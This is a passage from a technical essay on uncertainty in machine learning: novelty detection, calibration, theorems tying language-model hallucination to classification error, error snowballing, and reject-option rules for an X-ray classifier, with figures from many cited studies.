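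In their simplest example, each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar values scores −1.5 as stranger than 1, although −1.5 is much more likely to be familiar. The model's AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger numbers as stranger and approaches 0.92, the best possible result. A more accurate model of the familiar data can therefore be a worse detector.

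### High scores and contaminated benchmarks

Many published results look much better than this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports high AUROC across detectors and several kinds of unfamiliar input for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Even without special training, Hein and colleagues' digit network reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the unfamiliar images were grey photographs of animals and vehicles. A hospital that only needs to catch ordinary photographs among its X-rays may do well with such a detector, but these results are weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

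Flawed benchmarks have also skewed measurements of detector performance, mostly downward. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, to contamination in one test built from a standard document collection. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class, but they were in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from training, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections raised one alert, which Balachandran attributes to a hard pair rather than contamination.

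An older problem is that familiar objects appear in images meant to be unfamiliar. *ICONIC-444* (2026) cites airplanes in pictures of the sky and a "hayfield" class that overlaps with "hay". Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in 2023 that such objects appeared in more than half the images of some widely used test sets.

Cleaning the benchmarks does not remove the difficulty. In Balachandran's corrected tests, a classifier that had examples of the unfamiliar class still did better than detectors without them. Li and colleagues' hardest collection was one of the cleaned replacements. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's own test data that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of network and detector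 they tested also accepted at least 51% of these pictures. This is close to a worst case, because people had already mistaken every one of these pictures for a listed class.

More accurate classifiers do not necessarily make better detectors. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tried 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly above that. No method was best for every version.

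### Overconfidence then and now

In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that image classifiers gave high-confidence labels to pictures that no person could recognise. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that networks of the time were overconfident even on ordinary test images. This second result no longer holds for all neural networks, though people still quote it as a general fact about them.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

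ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total. ConvNeXt, a newer network, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures and had an ECE of 0.094, an average gap of 9.4 percentage points. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was 0.038. The newer networks' confidence scores were too low. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

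Blur, fog and similar image damage generally raise confidence relative to accuracy. This made the older networks more overconfident, but the newer ones often became better calibrated because they had started out underconfident. A correction fitted on clean images can then worsen calibration. On the most heavily damaged images, temperature scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another newer network, by 0.034.

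These findings only partly held in medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on skin images, calibration again got worse as damage made the networks less accurate. Recalibration worked less well for detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays than it did on everyday photographs.

Calibration can also worsen after training. CLIP, a network that matches pictures to written labels, had an average ECE of 5.0% on four altered versions of ImageNet, according to *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026). One method that adapts CLIP to new images during use raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2% but also raised its ECE to 28.5%.

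All of these tests use pictures whose correct label is on the list. Good calibration on them doesn't guarantee good calibration on the knee X-ray, for which every label on the list is wrong.

### Comparison with confabulation

When a classifier labels an image of a knee "pneumonia", the label has no more support than a birthday invented by a text generator. The ReLU theorem provides a clear example, since multiplying every number in the input by ten can raise the classifier's confidence from 69% to 99.97% without adding any evidence for the label.

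The confidence score matters mainly because it affects whether a radiologist checks a wrong label. A score of 0.55 is a warning that the label may be a guess. At 0.99, a wrong label looks the same as a correct one, and the radiologist has no particular reason to check it. The same is true of every wrong label if the hospital's screen shows only labels.

The classifier did not invent the diagnosis, as a confabulating system would, because the designers wrote the label "pneumonia" in advance. The confidence score is more like a confabulation, since nobody wrote "99.97%" in advance and nothing supports such a specific number for an image of a knee. But the designers decided what the number would describe, and the classifier can only fill in the value. It cannot make the claim vaguer or add another one. The score is therefore closer to a reading from a faulty thermometer than to an invented medical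 history, though it can mislead a doctor just as badly.

### The two kinds of doubt in text generators

Some systems can represent only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. A novelty detector treats all its training data as a single class, as Salehi and colleagues explain, so it can't be uncertain about which label to choose. Text generators can have both kinds. A model asked about an athlete may lack the right facts even though the name appeared often in its training data, or the name may never have appeared there.

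*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this on four versions of Bielik, a family of fairly small Polish language models. The questions were about famous, obscure and invented athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it began to answer. The better of two such measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. It separated famous from obscure names about as well, so the models were not merely reacting to odd-looking invented names.

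The models could recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. The largest model answered correctly all five times for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. The concentration measures did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the meanings of five answers to the same question worked better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but it was worse at detecting invented names (0.71 to 0.83), so the two tasks called for different measurements.

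Language models have a strong signal for whether a name is familiar, whereas the cat-and-truck network's features barely distinguished dogs from cats. A likely reason is that a language model has to predict the text that follows a name, and that text tends to differ between famous and obscure names. Recognising a name is also easier than detecting any possible unfamiliar input.

The signal had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. Prompting a model to rate its confidence may not reveal the uncertainty either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models that write about pictures gave nearly 100% confidence ratings for objects the pictures did not contain.

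## Whether a generator's errors reduce to a classifier's errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that a birthday invented by a language model and a classifier's wrong "pneumonia" label have the same cause, though they differ in form. They write that invented facts "originate simply as errors in binary classification", the task of sorting items into two groups. They support this with a theorem that applies to language models of any design. The theorem is sound, but it proves less than the quotation suggests.

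### Turning a generator into a classifier

A language model gives every possible text a probability, the product of its next-token probabilities. Choosing a threshold turns the model into a classifier that labels a text "valid" if its probability is above the threshold and "error" if not. Kalai and colleagues call this classification task Is-It-Valid, and they compare the classifier's error rate with the model's error rate when generating text.

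The comparison needs some assumptions. Every plausible reply to a question is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains no errors. Half of the classifier's test items are valid replies, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random with equal chances, so coin-flipping would get half the items wrong. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 is then

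err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the classifier's misclassification rate, and |V| is the number of valid replies. If |V| and |E| vary between questions, the theorem uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model writes something above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

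The proof for a single question bounds twice the misclassification rate, which equals the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. Every error above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of valid text below the threshold is at most δ more than the probability that the model writes something below it. That probability includes errors and at most |V| valid replies, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the valid replies contribute at most |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the theorem rearranged.

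A model with no information about somebody's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and its actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

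### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that only recites error-free training text. The theorem allows for such models through δ. For example, if the training text always gives a date, the model that answers "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in that text, so its δ is 1 and the bound is negative.

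Pretraining, the first stage of training, is unlikely to produce such models. It fits a model, called a base model, to a huge body of text by minimising the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p(x) over the text, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose that replies above the threshold make up 25% of the text but the model writes them 30% of the time. We can multiply the probabilities of these replies by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. The size of this slope always equals δ. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore can't be at a minimum of the loss unless δ is zero.

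Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of calibration. It compares, at a single threshold, how often a model writes certain text with how often such text occurs. Even a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero. A doctor therefore could not use a small δ to judge whether to trust a score of 0.82. Kalai and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding about calibration in the more familiar sense. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

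### Birthdays that appear only once

Theorem 2 concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out from a pattern as it can a sum it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr, to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data. It is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know".

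The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a sample are one of a kind, about a fifth of further examples will probably be new as well. A base model that imitates its training text will answer questions about these unseen people as readily as the text does, although it has nothing to go on. With N training examples, at least 99% of the time,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

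Suppose that 20% of 100 million training examples state a birthday that appears only once. There are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. Before subtracting δ, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With a million examples, it drops to 7.7%. With 10,000, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative. The model might still get many birthdays wrong, but the sample is too small for this proof to guarantee it.

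For large samples, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some algorithm with a δ of zero has an error rate of at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N for birthdays. In the case with 100 million examples, this limit is 20.1%. The theorem also fits the common observation that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears many times in the training data.

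### When there are only a few possible answers

The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 depends on there being many ways to be wrong. Theorem 3 covers multiple-choice questions with C options, one right answer and no "I don't know":

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach with any threshold. The bound needs no calibration term. The multiplier is almost 2 with 365 options, 1.5 with four, and exactly 1 with two. A text generator that can answer only "pneumonia" or "normal" therefore has an error rate of at least opt, as expected, since it is doing a classifier's job.

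Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end with "his mind". The model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so it can't separate valid from invalid endings. Both opt and the minimum error rate are 1/2. The model fails because it is the wrong type, not because a fact is missing from the training data, and the reduction covers that failure too. DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" may be similar, since DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, went through the word letter by letter and got it right.

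### A test with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how facts that appear only once in training relate to hallucination, using models whose training data they could control. They used Kalai and Vempala's (2024) earlier version of the birthday bound, under which the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus miscalibration and some small terms.

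Their simplest models predicted each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a rate of only 50% does not violate the bound. Versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, showed the same tendency after further training on invented biographies.

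Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, but its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Miscalibration reduces the lower bound on the error rate, but the actual rate doesn't have to fall.

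This is good evidence that one-off facts cause hallucination in small models. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the coefficients varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns studied only the direction of the effects. They did not test Theorem 1, which would have required measuring the misclassification rate. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. These initials and employers match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proposed the theory, so they seem to have reviewed its first experimental test.

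### Whether invented facts are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. It would also have a large δ, so the theorem does not usefully apply to it. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, though in practice most tests reward guessing.

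Xu and colleagues (2024) used the theory of computation to make a different argument for inevitability. They proved that there are questions with right answers on which any language model errs infinitely often. In their diagonal argument, they go through a list of all possible programs and define the right answers so that each program gets some wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. For example, if each whole number i from 0 upwards has probability (1/2)^(i+1), the numbers from 20 upwards form an infinite set with a total probability of about one in a million.

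Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises every answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With a 27-character alphabet and questions of up to 20 characters, it would need more than 10^30 examples. They don't suggest building it, and their objection to the diagonal argument still holds. The proof doesn't affect the birthday bound, because the program succeeds only once nearly every question people ask has appeared in the training data.

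Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, however large its training set. The question-and-answer database avoids hallucination because it gives no probability to unseen statements.

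*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a model with limited memory can make errors even when it has seen every fact, the data are perfect, and it only has to tell facts from non-facts. If it must accept every fact, and facts are rare among plausible statements, it needs log2(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, where ε is the share of non-facts that it wrongly accepts. Accepting 1% of them takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10. Guo and Li show that, under a standard training loss, a model with too little memory does better to give all facts high confidence and some non-facts the same confidence than to forget some facts or be unsure about everything. This supports the classification view better than the birthday bound does, because the errors are false positives and appear even when nothing is missing from the data.

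Theorem 2, unlike Theorem 1, needs the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that it would leave almost no room for discoveries. They replace it with a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If a model's statements from the frontier have a 50% chance of being true, it can expect one discovery per hallucination. At 10%, it can expect one per nine hallucinations. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more one-off facts made more discoveries.

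### From a shared bound to the same problem

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that classifies poorly must also make errors when it writes. But a model can make many errors when it writes and still classify almost perfectly, so invented facts and wrong labels are not the same problem. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 50% and one wrong date the other 50%. It invents a birthday half the time. As an Is-It-Valid classifier, it correctly accepts the right date, wrongly accepts one date, and rejects the other 363. Its misclassification rate is half of 1/364, or 0.14%, and its δ is zero. The theorem still holds because its lower bound on the generator's error rate is zero here.

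The theorem also concerns a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, while the hospital's classifier chooses a label for an X-ray image. The theorem therefore does not directly explain why the hospital's classifier gives a picture of a knee a score of 0.99. However, missing information, an unsuitable model or a shift in the data can cause both kinds of error.

The restriction to base models matters more in practice, because people mostly use chatbots that have had further training, which can increase δ and weaken the bound. The assumption of clean training data is less of a problem. Real text contains errors that a model can copy, and Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect this to increase the model's errors.

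The theorem also does not measure harm. It counts a reply as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. A discharge summary with a misspelt street would also count the same as one with an invented allergy, though only the allergy could change the patient's treatment.

A built-in classifier also doesn't guarantee that a model can catch its own errors, even if the model is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the correct ones. Some errors come with no sign of doubt. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked three models about passages that used familiar words in a special sense defined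 elsewhere. The models often gave the same wrong answer every time, and neither repeated questioning nor stated confidence reliably exposed the error.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

A model can sometimes identify a falsehood that it has just written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no". This answer was often wrong, and the models then justified it with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked about their false claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

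These models could classify the claims correctly and wrote them anyway, so poor classification can't be the whole explanation. The model had already written "no" and continued with text that fitted it. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and reduced them to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. The models are now old, but text generators still add their output to their own input, and the effect depends on that.

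A long text would contain more errors than a label even without this effect, because it makes more claims. If each of 50 claims independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36%. In *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for small open models in several languages, 60.4% of answers contained at least one false claim. In those answers, about half the claims were false on average. Errors evidently cluster in the same answers, but that could be because some questions are harder than others.

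To separate these explanations, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They then put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, over everything after the first sentence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer biographies are less accurate mainly because the model runs out of facts it has reliable information about.

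Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reached a different conclusion with Qwen3, a family of open models. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters, where the chance rose from 29% after a supported claim to about 50% after an unsupported one. The larger model made fewer false claims overall.

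That pattern alone could reflect difficult stretches of a topic. Chakrabarti therefore used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities where the two models disagreed, while keeping their average disagreement constant. This cut later false claims by 35–74% across six models. The result shows that what happens during writing matters, but the adjustment also adds information from a better model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first error. False claims that follow another false claim may also be harder to detect. Their semantic entropy, which measures differences in meaning between repeated answers, was 28–34% lower than that of the first false claim in a run.

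The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement. A wrong birth date in a biography is unlikely to lead to other errors, since the person's films or prizes don't depend on it. But a generator that wrongly answers that a number isn't prime needs a false factor to support that answer. Discharge summaries should show the same difference, since an invented diagnosis could lead to an invented treatment and follow-up appointment, while a wrong age might not lead to other errors.

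Errors have more chances to spread in longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models became less accurate as researchers put more errors into the models' earlier answers, and that this happened with larger models too. It did not happen with Qwen3 models when they reasoned before each answer. But reasoning does not always prevent the problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed attempts in the input reduced the performance of 11 models by 10–20% on reasoning tasks, and that the new errors resembled the old ones.

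Models can also recover from an early error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model ended with a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, corrected the error in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3%. Early mistakes may be more serious in research agents, which search for information and write reports over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced chains of dependent errors in these agents and found that, in those from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work.

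A false sentence from a text generator can lead to more false sentences because, unless someone supplies outside information, the generator has only the original input and its own text to continue from. A wrong X-ray label doesn't lead the classifier into further errors this way. A wrong insulin dose can lead a control policy into further errors, but the pump's next glucose reading may reveal the mistake.

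## The reject option: when a classifier should decline

A reject option is a rule that withholds the X-ray classifier's label and passes the case to someone else. The designers have to choose the minimum probability of being correct that a label needs before the classifier gives it. That minimum depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with no label.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard answer in 1970, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate and extend it. A right label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1, and abstaining costs d. If the best label has a chance p of being right, then

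expected cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

cost of abstaining = d

The classifier should answer only when p > 1 − d, because the expected loss from answering, 1 − p, is then lower than the loss from declining, d. Following this rule in each case also minimises the total expected loss, which is the sum over all cases.

The classifier gave the woman's X-ray a score of 0.82 for pneumonia. Suppose the score is well calibrated and a radiologist's second look costs a tenth as much as a wrong label. The threshold is then 0.9, and the classifier should abstain, because answering has an expected cost of 0.18 and abstaining costs 0.1. If the second look costs a quarter as much as a wrong label, the threshold drops to 0.75 and the classifier should answer. If it costs at least half as much, a classifier with two labels should never abstain, because the more likely label always has at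 least a 50% chance of being right.

In practice, some errors are usually worse than others. The general rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss, and to abstain if that loss exceeds d. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia has a loss of 10, a needless diagnosis has a loss of 1, and referral to a radiologist has a loss of 0.5. For a patient with a chance q of pneumonia, the expected loss is 10q for the label "normal" and 1 − q for the label "pneumonia". Both exceed 0.5 when q is between 5% and 50%. The classifier should therefore refer a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia to the radiologist, although the label "normal" would be right nine times in ten.

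A hospital may find it impossible to put a radiologist's minutes and a missed pneumonia on one scale. It could instead set the highest error rate it will accept among the labels the classifier gives, and label as many X-rays as that allows. Or it could start from how many X-rays its radiologists have time to read, and minimise the errors among the rest. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's: pick the label with the lowest expected cost and give it if that cost is below a threshold. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. (Cases exactly on the threshold may need a random choice.)

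The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. A real classifier has only estimates, so engineers usually set the threshold on held-out cases. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which guarantees an average error rate.

### The same rule as an exam penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models. The instructions state a confidence level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect a score of

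p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because the pt terms cancel. The model should answer only if its confidence is greater than t.

This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − d. To turn Chow's costs into exam points, subtract each cost from d and divide by d:

right: (d − 0)/d = 1

abstain: (d − d)/d = 0

wrong: (d − 1)/d = −(1 − d)/d = −t/(1 − t)

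Shifting and rescaling all the outcomes in this way never changes which option is best, so the decision is the same for a classifier that sends an X-ray to a radiologist and a language model that writes "I don't know".

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, but the September 2025 text of the paper gives 2. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above two thirds, so a model that followed the stated 75% threshold would lose points on average by declining questions on which it was 70% sure.

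Some school exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into each question because a single model could then do best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, the best model depends on the penalty, because heavier penalties favor models that abstain more often. A hospital can likewise change its classifier's threshold without retraining the network.

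Unlike the X-ray classifier, a text generator can also give a vaguer answer. If a model assigns 30% probability to an exact birthday but 80% to the season, then at t = 0.75 it should withhold the date but can name the season. Kalai and colleagues define the ideal answer as the most useful one in which the model's confidence is at least t.

### Coverage and accuracy on answered cases

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy on the remaining cases. How much accuracy rises depends on how well the confidence score orders the cases.

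Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly. If its scores order the cases perfectly, all 900 correct labels score higher than the 100 wrong ones. The classifier can then answer 900 cases without error, and its accuracy falls only if it answers more. If a is the accuracy on all cases and c is the coverage, the best possible accuracy is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. With a random ordering, accuracy stays at 90% however often the classifier abstains. The last column below gives invented but plausible figures for a good but imperfect ordering.

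| X-rays answered | Coverage | Accuracy, perfect ordering | Accuracy, imperfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 950 | 95% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| 900 | 90% | 100% | 94.4% |
| 800 | 80% | 100% | 97.0% |
| 500 | 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

At 90% coverage, the classifier with the imperfect ordering sends 100 X-rays to the radiologist, but only 50 of them have wrong labels. The other 50 wrong labels go to doctors. To reduce that number to five, the classifier has to abstain on half of all patients.

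### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the difference between the two accuracy columns, which they call the selective classification gap. In the table it is 5.6 percentage points at 90% coverage. They bound it by a sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + remaining slack

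Bayes noise arises when an X-ray does not contain enough information to determine the diagnosis. If two patients have identical images and only one has pneumonia, any classifier must get one of them wrong, and no score can show which. Approximation error arises when the network is too simple to find the best label. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. Statistical noise comes from measuring on a limited number of cases, and it halves when that number quadruples. The remaining slack covers imperfect training and shifts in the data.

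Ranking error is smaller than the gap may suggest. Suppose we knew each X-ray's true chance of being labelled correctly, and the 900 best cases had an average chance of 96%. Choosing those cases would raise accuracy from 94.4% to 96%, so the ranking error would be 1.6 points. No rule that orders cases by their chances could gain the other four points, because the perfect ordering uses the outcomes themselves.

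The theorem is weaker evidence for the list of causes than the experiments are. The sum is an upper bound, so the terms can add up to more than the gap. The approximation term also needs correcting. As Rabanser and Papernot define it, the term equals 1, its maximum, for a network that correctly labels clearly healthy lungs "normal", and 0 for one that labels them "pneumonia". The bound becomes valid if the term measures how much less likely the chosen label is to be right than the best label. But then the first two terms alone equal the error rate on answered cases, which is never smaller than the gap.

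Several of these used the average gap over all levels of coverage. Gemma 3, a family of open language models, answered multiple-choice questions, acting as a classifier whose labels were the answer letters. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the version with 4 billion parameters was right 59.6% of the time and had an average gap of 0.107. The 12-billion version was right 74.5% of the time and had a gap of 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions rated easiest and 0.316 on the quarter rated noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute that difference to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, and people can disagree about a hard question that has a definite answer.

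Shifts in the data can be just as harmful. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes an earlier version of this work, reports an average gap of 0.004 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.106 on heavily damaged ones. A hospital that tests abstention on its old scanner may therefore get much worse results on a new one.

Averaging accuracy over all coverage levels can hide what a hospital needs to know, because it gives accuracy on the most confident 10% of cases as much weight as accuracy at 90% coverage, where a useful classifier would probably operate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the error rate on answered cases suits a single threshold and should not be averaged over many. It proposes a different measure of risk for averaging.

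### Why rescaling the confidence score hardly helps

If recalibration turns every score of 0.95 into 0.85 and every 0.90 into 0.80, the scores may match the classifier's actual accuracy more closely, but the order of the cases stays the same. The hospital that wants answers on 900 of 1,000 X-rays will get them on the same 900 as before, with the same errors.

With two labels, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. With three or more, it can occasionally swap two cases. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher confidence before scaling (0.576 against 0.512), but dividing all the raw scores by 3 reverses the order (0.411 against 0.428). Such swaps require closely matched scores, and other researchers have found that they bring small improvements at best.

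Rabanser's thesis compares four methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Self-adaptive training changes the labels of doubtful examples during training. The ensemble averages the outputs of five networks that started from different random settings. The table gives the average gap, then the ECE; lower is better for both.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
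|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax score | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

This is clearest in the small network, where temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Averaging scores from five networks can change how images are ranked, because two images that get the same score from one network can get different scores from the others. But ensembles also tend to label more images correctly, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of higher accuracy from that of better ranking.

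Rabanser and Papernot also tested ordering more directly by training a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network can beat the classifier's own confidence score, the features contain information that the score lacks. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, the network clearly beat the plain and temperature-scaled scores but gained little over the ensemble's score.

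Advice on other kinds of recalibration has changed quickly. In August 2025, the thesis recommended some methods that group scores into bins or adjust each label separately, because they could improve the ranking of cases. Two months later, Rabanser and Papernot advised against these methods. Binning gives many cases the same score, so the choice among them becomes random. A 2024 study they cite found that both kinds of method made abstention worse.

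Recalibration still matters to a hospital that uses Chow's rule with a threshold based on costs. Suppose a second look costs a tenth as much as an error, which sets the threshold at 0.9, and the classifier gives scores of 0.95 to a group of X-rays that it labels correctly only 80% of the time. It will label them all, which costs twice as much on average as sending them to a radiologist. After recalibration, their scores fall to 0.80 and the classifier abstains. Recalibration helps the hospital choose the right point on the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but improving the trade-off itself requires scores that better rank the X-rays by how likely the classifier is to be right.

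### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

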